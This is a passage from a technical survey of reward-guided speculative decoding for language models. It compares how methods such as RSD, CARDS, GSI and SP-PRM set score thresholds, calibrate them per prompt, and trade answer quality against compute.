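where r is the score of the text including the new segment. The temperature β, which they set to 0.7, controls how forgiving the rule is. Suppose the prompt scores 2, the goal is 8.5 and n is 128 tokens. The threshold starts at 5.25 and stands at about 6.06 after 32 tokens. A text that scores 5.4 at that point passes 39% of the time, and one that scores 4 passes 5% of the time.

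The formula comes from rejection sampling, a method for drawing from a distribution that favours high scores. The exact version would compare each score with the highest possible score, which is unknown, and would reject nearly everything. CARDS replaces that maximum with the threshold τ(t). This makes the method practical to run, but it also makes all segments above the threshold equally acceptable, however high they score.

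How much of the shift between prompts does the schedule remove? If every score for a prompt moves by c, including that of the empty answer, the threshold moves by

(1 − α) · (1 − t/n) · c

With α = 0.5, the threshold corrects for half the shift at the start, a quarter in the middle and none at the end. On a prompt where all the scores are 3 points lower than usual, the text has to make up 1.5 points at first and the full 3 points by the end. A final segment that would just have passed on an ordinary prompt passes only about 1.4% of the time on this one. The published algorithm sets no limit on the number of attempts, so such a prompt could take a great deal of compute. Even the partial correction relies on the score of an empty answer, which Bradley–Terry training on finished answers does not determine.

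The goal is the same for every prompt. Li and colleagues used 8.5 for a Llama model and 9.0 for a Mistral model, each with its own ORM. They say in one place that they found their settings by grid search, and in another that they set the goal slightly above ARGS's score (7.85 for Llama and 8.85 for Mistral). Both can be true, and either way the goal reflects an average over a dataset. The goal was also much harder to reach with the Llama model's ORM. In the main results, CARDS averaged 8.30 with the Llama model, just short of its goal, and 12.49 with the Mistral model, far above it.

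They also compared the forgiving rule with a hard one, which rejects everything below τ(t):

| Rule | ORM score | Language model calls | ORM calls | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold | 9.01 | 1,090 | 47 | 105.9 |
| Soft threshold, β = 0.7 | 8.71 | 744 | 34 | 66.1 |

The soft rule took 38% less time and scored 0.3 points lower. That seems a good trade-off, although there are no GPT-4 ratings to show whether readers would notice the difference. The figures for the hard rule are puzzling. A hard threshold is the limit of the soft rule as β approaches 0, so a very small β should give similar results. But with β = 0.1 and the same goal, the ORM score was only 7.85 and generation took 1,805 language model calls. Either the two tests differed in some other setting or the results are very noisy, so the exact size of the trade-off is uncertain.

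Loosening the rule too far, to β = 2, lowered the average score to 3.50 and raised the number of language model calls to 1,083, even though a looser rule should reject fewer segments. Weak early segments probably leave the text far below the rising threshold, so later segments fail repeatedly. RSD can't get stuck this way because it makes one call to the target model after rejecting a step and then moves on.

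### Comparing the draft model with the target

Calling the target model on a low-scoring step helps only if the target writes a better one. In *Arbitrage*, Maheswaran, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) measured how often the target fails to do so. When RSD sent 70% of steps in mathematical problems to the target model, about 40% of all steps were rewritten without scoring higher than the draft, so more than half of the calls to the target were wasted. In some cases the PRM had given a low score to a draft step that was essentially right, and in others both models made the same mistake.

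Their method makes the decision depend on the advantage of the target over the draft:

Δ = score of the target's step − score of the draft's step

An ideal rule would call the target only when Δ exceeds a cutoff, the λ from the earlier derivation. Given the draft step, the expected value of Δ is R − r, so requiring this expected value to exceed λ means rejecting the draft when r < R − λ. This is closer to RSD's own theory than a fixed δ is, because the threshold on the draft's score moves with R.

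Computing Δ requires running the target model, so Maheswaran and colleagues trained a small router to predict whether Δ is positive. They had the draft and target models write the next step from the same points in solutions to 30,000 mathematics questions, scored both versions with a PRM, and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the results. The router's only inputs are the text so far and the draft step. It was right about 70% of the time when the draft was good enough and 73% when the target was better. Its output correlated only weakly with the actual advantage (a rank correlation of 0.15), partly because most advantages are close to zero. The router still cut the time per problem by a factor of up to 1.62 on MATH500 and 1.97 on a harder set of olympiad problems, at the same accuracy as RSD.

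The router predicts the chance of an improvement but not its size, so it can choose badly. For example, it could choose a target step with a 60% chance of being 0.1 better and a 40% chance of being 0.5 worse, although such a step loses 0.14 on average.

This approach is appealing for preference ORMs because c(x) appears in both scores and cancels out of Δ. A developer could collect pairs of steps for open-ended prompts, score them with an ORM and train a router on the differences, without needing a common zero. However, the experiments cover only mathematics with PRMs, and a router for general writing would inherit the ORM's mistakes in ranking unfinished text.

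*Guided Speculative Inference* (GSI) also involves the target model in the decision, but through probabilities. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, draw several steps from the draft model and give each a "tilted" score:

tilted score = r + (1/b) · log( target's probability of the step / draft's probability of the step )

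They set b to 20. The target model can compute its probability for a finished step in a single pass, which is much faster than writing the step itself. The software picks a step at random, strongly favouring high tilted scores, and accepts it if its tilted score is at least 0.5. Otherwise it draws new steps from the target model. If a step scores 0.6 but is only a twentieth as likely under the target model as under the draft model, the adjustment is −3.0 / 20 = −0.15, and the tilted score of 0.45 is below the threshold.

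The tilt makes the rule stricter. With four draws per step and models from the Qwen2.5-Math family, GSI accepted 76.7% of draft steps, while RSD with δ = 0.7 accepted 94.9% and so rarely used the target model. GSI was more accurate but slower. Like ordinary speculative decoding, it also sometimes rejects a correct step because the target model would have phrased it differently.

With a preference ORM, the cutoff of 0.5 would be as arbitrary as any other, because adding a constant to r also raises the tilted score. But Geuter and colleagues also tested a version without the cutoff, which chooses only among the draft model's steps. The constant cancels in this version, and their proof that the output approaches the ideal distribution as the number of draws grows applies to it. This version was less accurate in their tests, though the gap narrowed as they drew more steps.

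In *SPECS*, Cemri, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) reverse the order of the models. The target model writes first, and the draft model takes over once a PRM score passes a threshold. They had the target write the first eight steps of each solution and then let one model or the other finish. The draft model solved nearly as many problems as the target when the PRM scored those steps above 0.5, but almost none when the score was below 0.5.

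Letting the stronger model write the opening makes sense for stories and letters, because their openings constrain everything that follows. But a preference ORM's scores have an arbitrary baseline for each prompt, so when the switch happens would depend on that baseline. Scores also tend to rise with length, so the text might pass the threshold just by getting longer.

### Cutoffs on rank

*Selective Regenerative Decoding* uses the same two cutoffs, 0.3 and 0.5, for every prompt when it applies preference ORMs to AlpacaEval. This works because the cutoffs apply to a candidate's rank, scaled so that the best of a prompt's n candidates gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the others are evenly spaced between them. The software keeps candidates at 0.5 or above, discards those at 0.3 or below, and repairs the rest. With ten candidates, it keeps five, repairs two and discards three.

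To repair a candidate, the method looks for the first checkpoint after which the score falls, keeps the text up to that point, and has the same model rewrite the rest with more randomness. Checking whether the score falls means comparing two scores for the same prompt, so the constant cancels here too. On AlpacaEval, with four pairings of language models and preference ORMs, the method typically matched best-of-N while generating a similar amount of text or less.

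The cutoffs still need tuning. On MATH500, raising the upper cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced accuracy from 54.4% to 44.7%. Because the cutoffs apply to ranks, the software keeps five of ten candidates even if all ten are bad.

### Calibrating δ for each prompt

A developer who has only a preference ORM can estimate the level of each prompt before using a threshold. The theory recommends R − λ, and R is an average, so a few samples are enough for a rough estimate. The target model writes several versions of the first step, the ORM scores them, and the software sets

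δ = average score of the target's samples − λ

Suppose four samples for the packing list score 4.6, 3.1, 4.9 and 3.4, and four for the apology score −2.2, −3.9, −3.4 and −2.5. The averages are 4.0 and −3.0. With a price of 0.5, δ is 3.5 for the packing list and −3.5 for the apology, so the software now accepts the good and fair paragraphs for both prompts and rejects the poor ones. If individual scores typically vary by 1.5 points, an average of four is typically off by about 0.75, which is noticeable but small compared with the 7-point difference between the two prompts.

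This δ suits only the first step, since scores tend to rise as the text grows. To get a baseline for each later step, the developer can have the draft model write a few complete answers, then score each one with the ORM at every paragraph break. With a draft model of 1 billion parameters and a target of 8 billion, four such answers take about half as much computation as one answer from the target, not counting the ORM. The developer can then add the gap between the two models' scores on the first step to each baseline. For a short reply, this could easily take more computation than RSD saves, and it would be simpler to let the target model write the whole answer.

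Collecting the estimate during generation takes less compute. RSD doesn't score the target model's rewrites, but each one already provides a sample of what the target can do on this prompt. Scoring them would take one more ORM pass per rejected step and would let the software start with a rough guess for δ and correct it as it goes. This works best when the guess is too high. If it is too low, the software accepts every step and gets no rewrites to score, so it should send the first step or two to the target model regardless of their score.

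The developer could also use only the draft model's samples and set δ at, say, the score that 30% of them fall below. This controls how much the target model is used, and choosing δ requires no calls to it. But it sends about 30% of the steps to the target model on every prompt, even when the draft model's writing is already excellent or all of it needs replacing.

A last option is to set the threshold on the change in score, meaning the score after the step minus the score before it. The constant c(x) cancels, and the software already has both scores. However, this requires scores to be steady from one step to the next. In the smaller of the ordinary ORMs that Nikulkov tested, a single extra token typically moved the score by 2.8 points, so noise would mostly determine which steps passed the threshold.

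Neither RSD nor CARDS tested this kind of calibration. Its value depends on how much an ORM's average score differs between prompts. A developer can check this in an afternoon by scoring a few sampled openings for each of a hundred typical prompts. If the averages vary less between prompts than the scores vary within each prompt, one fixed δ will do little harm.

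## An outcome reward model in place of a process reward model on AlpacaEval

*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* includes one experiment on open-ended prompts, in which a preference ORM replaces the usual PRM. The resulting answers were much better than the draft model's but clearly worse than the target model's.

### The experiment

AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions like those people give to chatbots. A language-model judge compares the tested system's answer to each instruction with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the system wins.

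The draft model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The scorer was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an ORM with unbounded scores. Steps ended at blank lines, as in RSD's other tests, and RSD kept the draft steps that scored at least 0. The researchers chose this threshold without extensive tuning.

| System | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Equivalent wins out of 805 |
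|---|---|---|
| Draft model alone | 7.09% | 57 |
| RSD with the ORM | 18.85% | 152 |
| Target model alone | 24.47% | 197 |

The draft model wrote 65% of the tokens without help. RSD recovered about two thirds of the gap between the two models:

(18.85 − 7.09) / (24.47 − 7.09) = 11.76 / 17.38 ≈ 68%

This share is a rough estimate because it is based on 805 prompts. If each comparison is a simple win or loss and the errors in the three win rates are independent, the 95% range runs from about 48% to 87%. The true range is probably narrower, because all three systems answered the same prompts. RSD scored 5.6 points below the target, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

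The 68% figure is higher than we would expect if the win rate rose linearly with the target model's share of the text. A 35% share would then give 7.09 + 0.35 × 17.38 ≈ 13.2%. RSD did 5.7 points better, which suggests that the ORM used the target model where it helped more than average. But the relationship may not be linear. If a strong first paragraph improves the rest of the answer, a few well-timed calls to the target could produce most of the gain. If the judge marks an answer down for any weak paragraph, replacing a third of them at random might achieve very little.

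Some of the 11.76-point gain may come from scoring complete answers. When the draft model answers in a single paragraph, the first step is the whole answer, so the ORM scores the kind of text it was trained on. RSD then either keeps the draft model's answer or has the large model write a new one. Separate win rates for one-step and many-step answers would show how much of the gain came from scoring partial responses.

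### Why the mathematics results don't settle ORM against PRM

RSD with a PRM often beat the target model on mathematical problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for δ = 0.7 and a PRM with 7 billion parameters. The averages cover six benchmarks in mathematics and science.

| Draft and target models | MATH500, target alone | MATH500, RSD | Average, target alone | Average, RSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
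| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | 83.2 | 84.6 | 65.3 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B and 72B | 85.6 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5 general, 1.5B and 7B | 77.4 | 75.0 | 59.9 | 59.4 |
| Llama, 1B and 8B | 49.4 | 50.4 | 41.4 | 41.9 |

The paper also ran each pair with a smaller PRM. Across all eight combinations, RSD's average was above the target's in seven.

RSD's best-known result is 88.0% on MATH500, against 85.6% for the target model alone. The 7-billion-parameter draft model solves 83.2% by itself, 2.4 points below the target, so it gives RSD many strong steps to keep. The two models were much further apart on AlpacaEval, where the target's win rate was about 3.5 times the draft's.

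The last row is a closer match to AlpacaEval because it uses the same pair of Llama models. The draft model was far behind the target here too, solving only 38.0% of MATH500 even with a majority vote over 16 answers, yet RSD slightly outperformed the target. So a weak draft model can't be the whole reason for the shortfall on AlpacaEval.

But the switch to an ORM isn't the only difference between the mathematics and AlpacaEval tests. The PRM's threshold of 0.7 came with a sweep of nearby values, while the ORM's threshold of 0 did not. A mathematics benchmark also checks only the final answer, so a clumsy paragraph from the draft model doesn't lower the score if its result is right, whereas the AlpacaEval judge reads every paragraph. If the draft model writes two dull paragraphs of advice and the ORM accepts both, the answer can lose to GPT-4 Turbo even though it contains no mistakes. For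 this reason alone, RSD could fall below the target model on AlpacaEval even with an excellent PRM.

The advantage in mathematics is also less certain than the table suggests. *R-Stitch* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reran RSD with a 7-billion-parameter target. On its MATH test, RSD solved 81.6% of the problems and the target alone solved 86.0%. RSD also did worse than the target on AIME, a set of competition problems, but matched it on another competition set and beat it on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems. *R-Stitch* attributes RSD's weaker results to PRMs that transfer poorly to new pairs of models. So the comparison with AlpacaEval is between an ORM that fell short of the target once and PRMs that usually matched or beat it.

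### What the missing controls would show

The most useful addition would be a control that calls the target model just as often but ignores the scores. The constant rule from the RSD paper's mathematics tests would do this, with its probability set so that the target again wrote 35% of the tokens. That rule did worst in those tests but still beat the draft model alone, so calling the target helped even at random, and using the PRM's scores helped further. Without this control on AlpacaEval, we can't tell how much of the 11.76 points came from calling the target and how much from using the scores.

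A coin flip may be too weak a control. ORM scores often rise as a text grows, so a threshold of 0 could reject many first paragraphs and pass most later ones, whatever their quality. A stricter control would replay the sequence of acceptances and rejections from a different prompt with the same number of steps. This would keep the number and position of calls to the target but make them independent of the text. If the replay also reached about 19%, the ORM would be no better than a rule such as having the large model write the opening.

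A sweep of δ would show whether 0 was a poor choice. A very low threshold gives the draft model's 7.09%, and a very high one gives the target's 24.47%. If the curve rises above 24.47% somewhere in between, the ORM can do what the PRM did in mathematics, and the published result understates the ORM's ability. If it doesn't, tuning δ won't fix the problem. Because the ORM's scores have no fixed range, it makes sense to pick thresholds that reject, for example, 20%, 35%, 50% and 70% of the draft model's steps on a separate set of prompts. Each point on the curve is most informative when compared with the random control at the same rejection rate.

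If the sweep never beats the target, the developer could run both models at every step and keep whichever step the ORM scores higher. This is the ideal rule behind the router that Maheswaran and colleagues trained. If even these answers lost to the target's, the likely cause would be how the ORM scores partial text, or the practice of choosing one step at a time.

Testing a PRM on the same 805 prompts would isolate the effect of the scorer, but PRMs for general writing are scarce. A developer could more easily do the reverse and use the Skywork ORM on MATH500, with the same two Llama models and a newly tuned threshold. If RSD still matched the target model there, the shortfall on AlpacaEval would have more to do with the task than with the type of reward model. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an ORM trained on general preferences may be poor at algebra.

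The experiment also lacks a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a system would win if its answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. Language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers, and RSD could easily change the length. If the draft model's closing paragraph gets a low score, the software discards it, along with the decision to stop, and the target model may continue for several more paragraphs. An ORM that favours longer text would also accept padding from the draft model. A length-controlled figure well below 18.85% would mean that part of the improvement came from extra length.

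Two easier checks would also help. The first is a direct comparison between RSD and the target. Both lose to GPT-4 Turbo in most comparisons, and these shared losses don't show which of the two was better, so a direct comparison would be more sensitive. The second is best-of-N with the small model and the same ORM, which would test whether stepwise selection is worth the extra effort. In mathematics, using the larger PRM to choose among 16 complete answers from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model solved 52.6% of MATH500. RSD solved 50.4% with the same models and PRM, although it had the higher average over the six benchmarks.

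### What the scorer costs

The RSD paper estimates computation with the standard rule that a model with N parameters performs about 2N arithmetic operations per token. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token, and by this rule reading a token takes as much computation as writing one. The paper gives no such estimate for AlpacaEval, but one is easy to calculate with this rule.

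In the table below, model sizes are rounded to 1 and 8 billion parameters, the 65% is taken as the draft model's share of the final answer, and rejected steps are assumed to be as long as their replacements. The prompt is excluded.

| Work for each token of the final answer | Tokens processed | Billion operations |
|---|---|---|
| Draft model writes all steps, including rejected ones | 1.00 | 2.0 |
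| Target model writes the replacements | 0.35 | 5.6 |
| ORM reads every draft step | 1.00 | 16.0 |
| RSD in total | | 23.6 |
| Target model alone | 1.00 | 16.0 |

RSD needs about 48% more arithmetic than letting the target model write everything, because the ORM is the same size as the target model and reads as many tokens as the target would have written. Without the ORM, RSD would need 7.6 billion operations, less than half as many as the target model alone.

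Even this total is too low, because each model must also process the text the others generated. The ORM must process the target's replacements before scoring the next step, which adds 5.6 billion operations per token. The target must process the accepted draft text before continuing, which adds up to 10.4 billion, and the draft model must process text from the target, which adds 0.7 billion. The total could reach 40.3 billion, or 2.5 times the target's. These figures assume that the software stores the ORM's intermediate results. If it reprocesses the whole answer at every step instead, scoring a five-step answer takes about three times as much computation.

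The paper describes the overhead of scoring as minimal, which is much more accurate for waiting time than for the amount of arithmetic. Maheswaran and colleagues explain that generation speed depends mainly on how fast the hardware can move data from memory, because the model produces one token at a time. Scoring a whole paragraph takes a single pass, so the hardware loads the model's weights once instead of once per token.

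If one unit is the time needed to load 1 billion parameters, the target model alone takes 400 × 8 = 3,200 units to write a 400-token answer in five steps. With RSD, the draft model takes 400 units to write 400 tokens, including the rejected ones. The target takes 1,120 units to write 140 tokens, and the ORM takes 40 units for five passes. The total is 1,560 units, about half the target's time alone, and the ORM accounts for under 3% of the total. The remark is correct for one user with an otherwise idle GPU. On a busy server, each load of the weights serves many users at once, so arithmetic limits the speed and the advantage can disappear.

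The remark was also better justified in the paper's largest mathematics test, where the 7-billion-parameter PRM needs only about a tenth as many operations per token as the 72-billion-parameter target. On AlpacaEval, the scorer and the target were the same size.

Measured times only partly support the simple estimate. In *R-Stitch*'s rerun, RSD was 14% to 34% faster than its 7-billion-parameter target on three mathematics benchmarks and 30% slower on Minerva. Geuter and colleagues, who score several drafts per step, found that their 7-billion-parameter PRM took a significant share of the running time. In *Selective Regenerative Decoding*, a 7-billion-parameter reward model took 1.29 of 7.21 seconds per MATH500 problem with 10 candidates, and 13.53 of 29.76 seconds with 100. Scoring takes little time for a single candidate, but its share of the running time grows as the software scores more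 text at once.

Ordinary speculative decoding is a strong alternative to RSD when the scorer is this large. Checking each draft token with the target model takes the same 16 billion operations as scoring it with the ORM, and the win rate should in theory match the target's 24.47%. RSD's win rate is 5.6 points lower, so it has to be noticeably faster to be worth using, but the AlpacaEval results don't show whether it is.

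A smaller ORM, with 1 billion parameters, would cut the total in the table from 23.6 to 9.6 billion operations, 40% below the target model's. In mathematics, shrinking the PRM from 7 to 1.5 billion parameters lowered the Llama pair's average only from 41.9% to 41.5%. That is encouraging, but small ORMs have ranked unfinished answers poorly, so a developer would need to test one before relying on it.

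Another option is to merge the scorer with the target model, which would also reduce the memory needed. The RSD paper merged the weights of a 7-billion-parameter target and PRM in mathematics, and the average rose from 66.1% to 66.7%. The target and the ORM on AlpacaEval both belong to the Llama 3.1 family and are the same size, so they are natural candidates for merging.

### Later attempts outside mathematics

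Later researchers have applied parts of this design to open-ended prompts and software agents, but none of the experiments below uses RSD's combination of a small draft model, a larger target model and an ORM with a fixed threshold.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, remove the scorer. Their method, SSS, first trains the small draft model on human preferences and leaves the large target model unchanged. Ordinary speculative decoding would then reject most of what the draft model had learned, because it accepts tokens according to how likely the target model is to generate them. With one pair of models, preference training cut the acceptance rate from 33% to 8%.

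SSS instead compares the target with the draft model as it was before preference training:

chance of accepting a token = min(1, target's probability / untuned draft's probability)

Suppose the tuned draft model proposes "sorry" with a probability of 0.4, while the untuned draft gives it 0.2 and the target gives it 0.25. The ordinary rule accepts the word with a probability of 0.25 / 0.4, or about 63%. SSS always accepts it, because the target gives it at least as high a probability as the untuned draft does. SSS therefore preserves the tuned draft's preference for "sorry" without needing an ORM to score partial sentences.

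The tests used HH-RLHF dialogues of up to 128 tokens. A separate ORM, which played no part in the generation, scored the answers. These are the results with Llama-3-8B as the target and a draft model of half a billion parameters:

| Method | Separate ORM's score | Calls to the target | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 5.63 | 128 | 6.5 |
| Ordinary speculative decoding | 5.74 | 58.6 | 7.6 |
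| SSS | 6.14 | 86.2 | 10.7 |
| CARDS | 6.41 | 790.7 | 45.7 |
| Best-of-10 | 6.37 | 1,280 | 58.0 |

SSS got about 69% of best-of-10's improvement in less than a fifth of the time, but it was still slower than the target model alone. CARDS and best-of-10 were limited to ORMs no larger than the draft model, which probably hurt their results.

The results with two older targets are harder to trust. Ordinary speculative decoding should score the same as the target alone, but it scored 2.00 when one target alone scored 3.21, and 3.85 when the other scored 3.13. These figures come from single runs, and SSS improved on the same two targets by amounts similar to these unexplained differences, 0.67 and 0.93.

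The AlpacaEval tests in *Selective Regenerative Decoding*, where rank cutoffs roughly matched best-of-N, used two preference ORMs, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 and RM-Mistral-7B. The tests paired these with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct and called the ORM every 10 decoding steps. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the win rates were well above those of a single sample. This is some evidence that preference ORMs can guide partial answers to AlpacaEval prompts, but the same language model wrote the repairs, so the tests don't show when to call a larger one. The win rates also can't be compared directly with RSD's 18.85% because the judges were different.

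In *Vanguard*, Mao, Fan and colleagues (2026) keep the draft and target models but change the model that judges the draft's steps, for agents that use websites, phones and simulated homes. A 2-billion-parameter draft model proposes four versions of the next step. A general decision model takes the task and the screen as input and estimates the probability that each version is right. If the highest probability reaches a threshold, the software keeps that version. Otherwise, an 8-billion-parameter target model writes the step. The threshold was 0.5 for websites and phones and 0.451 for household tasks.

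The system was at least as accurate as the target on every agent task, and significantly more accurate on the web and household tasks, although the target wrote only a minority of the steps. Mao and colleagues also compared several judges, including random choice among the candidates, at about the same share of target calls, which is the kind of control missing from the AlpacaEval experiment. Their judge was the most accurate, tied only by a 32-billion-parameter model on the web task.

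If their probabilities are accurate for the steps the software selects, at most half of the accepted steps can be wrong at a threshold of 0.5, and usually far fewer are. A developer can check those probabilities against recorded answers because an agent's next click is either right or wrong. A paragraph of advice has no such answer to check against, and a threshold of δ = 0 on an ORM's score doesn't imply any particular error rate.

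## Scorers trained on unfinished text, and how much they gain

The ORM in RSD's AlpacaEval test was trained only on finished answers. Several methods instead train a scorer on unfinished text, without asking people to label steps. These scorers usually lead to better answers. But the extra training often improves the choice among finished answers by about as much, so better scoring of unfinished text can't explain the whole gain.

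### Copying the verdict onto the opening

The simplest method reuses ordinary preference data. Rashid and colleagues cut both answers in a pair after the same number of tokens and label the preferred answer's opening as the better one. They then apply the Bradley–Terry loss to the openings:

loss at length i = −log σ( r(x, first i tokens of y⁺) − r(x, first i tokens of y⁻) )

The label copied from a full answer to its opening can look wrong for the opening alone. If readers preferred the slow ghost story about the four plates, its dull opening gets the winning label too. Over many pairs, the scorer can learn from these labels which openings tend to belong to winning answers. Rashid and colleagues state this as a lemma. With unlimited data and a flexible enough scorer, σ of the difference between two openings' scores equals the probability that people prefer the answer containing the first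 opening.

The lemma can't hold exactly in general. Suppose opening P leads equally often to answers scoring 3 and −3, Q always leads to a score of 0, and R always leads to a score of 3. P and Q each beat the other half the time, so they need equal scores. R would then have to beat both equally often, but it beats Q 95% of the time and P only 75% of the time. No scorer that gives each opening one number can match all three probabilities, so training can only approximate them. The endings also come from the preference data, not from the model that will finish the text.

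Rashid and colleagues trained a scorer for summaries of Reddit posts on pairs of openings. With as many of these as there were original pairs, training took only about an hour on four GPUs. The average reward was 1.64, barely above the 1.57 that ARGS reached with an ordinary ORM. Doubling the number of pairs raised the reward to 2.36, and using three times as many gave 2.23.

Xie and colleagues worry that copied labels can damage a scorer's sense of what good text looks like, since a good answer may contain a poor passage. Their method, SP-PRM, uses the same loss but checks every pair of openings with a second ORM, called the reference. On HH-RLHF, they trained a 2-billion-parameter scorer and used a 7-billion-parameter reference. If the reference prefers the losing answer's opening, they drop the pair. Otherwise they multiply its loss by a weight:

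w = 1 / H, where H = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p) and p = σ(the reference's score gap)

H is the entropy of the reference's prediction, so it is large when the prediction is close to 50/50. A score gap of 0.2 gives a pair a weight of about 1.5 and a gap of 5 gives a weight of about 25, so pairs with large gaps count far more than close ones.

The filter also removes some of the most informative examples. The reference is an ordinary ORM, so it may score the slow ghost-story opening below the shallow one. Training on the copied labels would correct that mistake, but SP-PRM discards the pair. The filter therefore keeps the scorer close to how an ORM scores unfinished text, but loses some of the evidence about which openings lead to better finished texts.

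SP-PRM needs no new labels, only the reference's scores. Xie and colleagues cut each pair at an average of about five random points, which turned a fifth of the HH-RLHF training set into about 291,000 pairs of openings. Training made the scorers modestly better at picking the preferred answer from its first 50 tokens. The largest scorer was right 64.7% of the time, compared with about 60% for ORMs before this training.

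### Learning the average outcome

In mathematics, an answer key can replace the preference pairs. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled 100 solutions to each training question and marked the final answers 1 for right and 0 for wrong. They copied each solution's mark, y, to all of its steps and trained a model f with squared error:

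loss = sum over steps t of ( f(x, steps 1 to t) − y )²

For each partial solution, the f that minimizes squared error is the share of solutions starting with it that end correctly. This is the value function of the model that wrote the solutions. OVM therefore learns to predict how likely a partial solution is to end correctly, without needing step labels or continuations sampled partway through a solution.

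Training OVM on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, required only the 7,473 final answers, whereas labelling every step would have taken about 2.6 million annotations. Yu and colleagues warn that a value model may need much more training data than a scorer trained on step labels, and they didn't test whether OVM generalises to other tasks.

Open-ended text has no answer key, but an ORM can grade the finished answers. In *OpenPRM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each prompt, scored them with existing ORMs and split them into sentences. They merged nearly identical sentences at the same point in different answers into one node of a tree. A node's value is the average final score of the answers that pass through it.

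Suppose five answers about the wine stain begin by blotting it and score 3, 3, 3, −1 and −1. The value of that opening is their average, 1.4. If three other answers begin by recommending a dry cleaner and all score 1, the value of their opening is 1. For general instructions, Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs of openings whose values differed by at least 1, so they would exclude this pair, which differs by 0.4. They used the Bradley–Terry loss to train on the remaining pairs, treating the higher-valued opening as the better partial answer. They also mixed in pairs of whole answers.

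The tree avoids sampling new continuations from every sentence, but it still requires a lot of generated text. Sampling 64 answers for each of about 60,000 general prompts produced some 3.8 million answers, which yielded about 70,000 pairs of partial answers. The averages can also cover very few answers. In the example tree that Zhang and colleagues print, two of the three answers share a first sentence, and every later sentence belongs to only one answer. The average for each later sentence is therefore just a copy of that answer's final score.

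Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, get partial scores from whole-answer training by changing how the model computes a score. Their "implicit PRM" uses two language models, a tuned one and a fixed reference:

r(x, y) = β · log( tuned model's probability of y / reference model's probability of y )

They train the tuned model on whole answers, either with preference pairs or with right-or-wrong labels. With l = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second loss is

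loss = −l · log σ(r) − (1 − l) · log(1 − σ(r))

A language model's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so the score of a partial answer is the sum so far. If the tuned model assigns a sentence twice the probability that the reference model does, that sentence adds β · log 2 to the score, or about 0.035 at their β of 0.05.

Under Rashid and colleagues' theorem, an ORM can divide a final score among its tokens in any way. An implicit PRM cannot, because each model's probabilities must add up to 1. Yuan and colleagues prove that its partial score equals the "soft" value of its own final scores, averaged over the reference model's completions. This result is exact, but it holds for any two language models, even if the training went badly. It guarantees that the partial score matches the final score in this sense, but not that either measures quality.

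Developing the cross-entropy version took about one thirty-ninth as much computation as Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling eight continuations. On competition mathematics, the best implicit PRM averaged 50.4% accuracy when choosing among finished solutions, compared with 47.8% for Math-Shepherd trained on the same data. Further training on step labels didn't help. Scoring normally requires running both language models, but dropping the reference model made little difference when the tuned model started from one that had already undergone preference training. Yuan and colleagues didn't use the scorer to guide generation.

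### Which scores can support a threshold

Prefix training, SP-PRM and OpenPRM all keep the Bradley–Terry loss, so the level of their scores is still arbitrary for each prompt. These scorers may rank steps better than an ORM without making a fixed threshold any safer.

OVM's output is a probability, so a well-calibrated 0.5 means the same for every question. That depends on having right-or-wrong labels.

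An implicit PRM scores a partial answer above 0 exactly when the tuned model assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does. Both models assign probability 1 to the empty text, so the score starts at 0 for every prompt. A developer can't add 2 to every answer's score, because the tuned model's probabilities would then add up to more than 1.

A threshold of 0 would still be too strict for many texts, because the reference model's own writing scores below 0 on average, and this average tends to fall as the text grows. A developer would therefore need to lower the threshold for longer texts or judge each step by its own contribution to the score. Yuan and colleagues did not test either rule.

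### SP-PRM's gains in dialogue

Xie and colleagues used their retrained scorer in several search methods on HH-RLHF. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged the guided answer at least as good as an unguided one.

| Method | ORM, 3B model | SP-PRM, 3B model | ORM, 8B model | SP-PRM, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 56.33 | 57.00 | 52.67 | 55.33 |
| Token-level beam search | 61.67 | 62.33 | 59.00 | 61.33 |
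| Chunk-level beam search | 68.00 | 74.33 | 66.00 | 70.33 |
| CARDS | 62.33 | 66.33 | 65.67 | 67.33 |
| Best-of-16 | 69.00 | 67.00 | 67.33 | 71.33 |
| Best-of-64 | 71.67 | 77.67 | 70.33 | 75.00 |

Chunk-level beam search with the 3-billion-parameter model improved most, from 68.0% to 74.3%. A single difference of that size could be due to chance, but the rate rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, so the retrained scorer is probably better overall.

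Best-of-64 scores only finished answers, yet it improved by 6.0 and 4.7 points, almost the same as chunk-level beam search. Averaged over both language models, the four stepwise methods gained 2.8 points and the two best-of-N methods 3.2. If SP-PRM had only corrected the scores of partial text, best-of-N shouldn't have improved.

The same thing happened on AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, where a lower attack success rate is better. SP-PRM lowered the rate by 2.7 and 2.4 points with chunk-level beam search, and by 3.2 and 2.7 points with best-of-64.

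### Separating better judgement from better guidance

Mathematics shows more clearly both the harm that an ORM can do partway through an answer and the difficulty of explaining the improvement. These are the results of Xie and colleagues on GSM8K with a 1-billion-parameter language model, which solved 54.0% of the problems without guidance:

| Method | ORM | SP-PRM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
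| ARGS | 45.5% | 52.5% | 7.0 |
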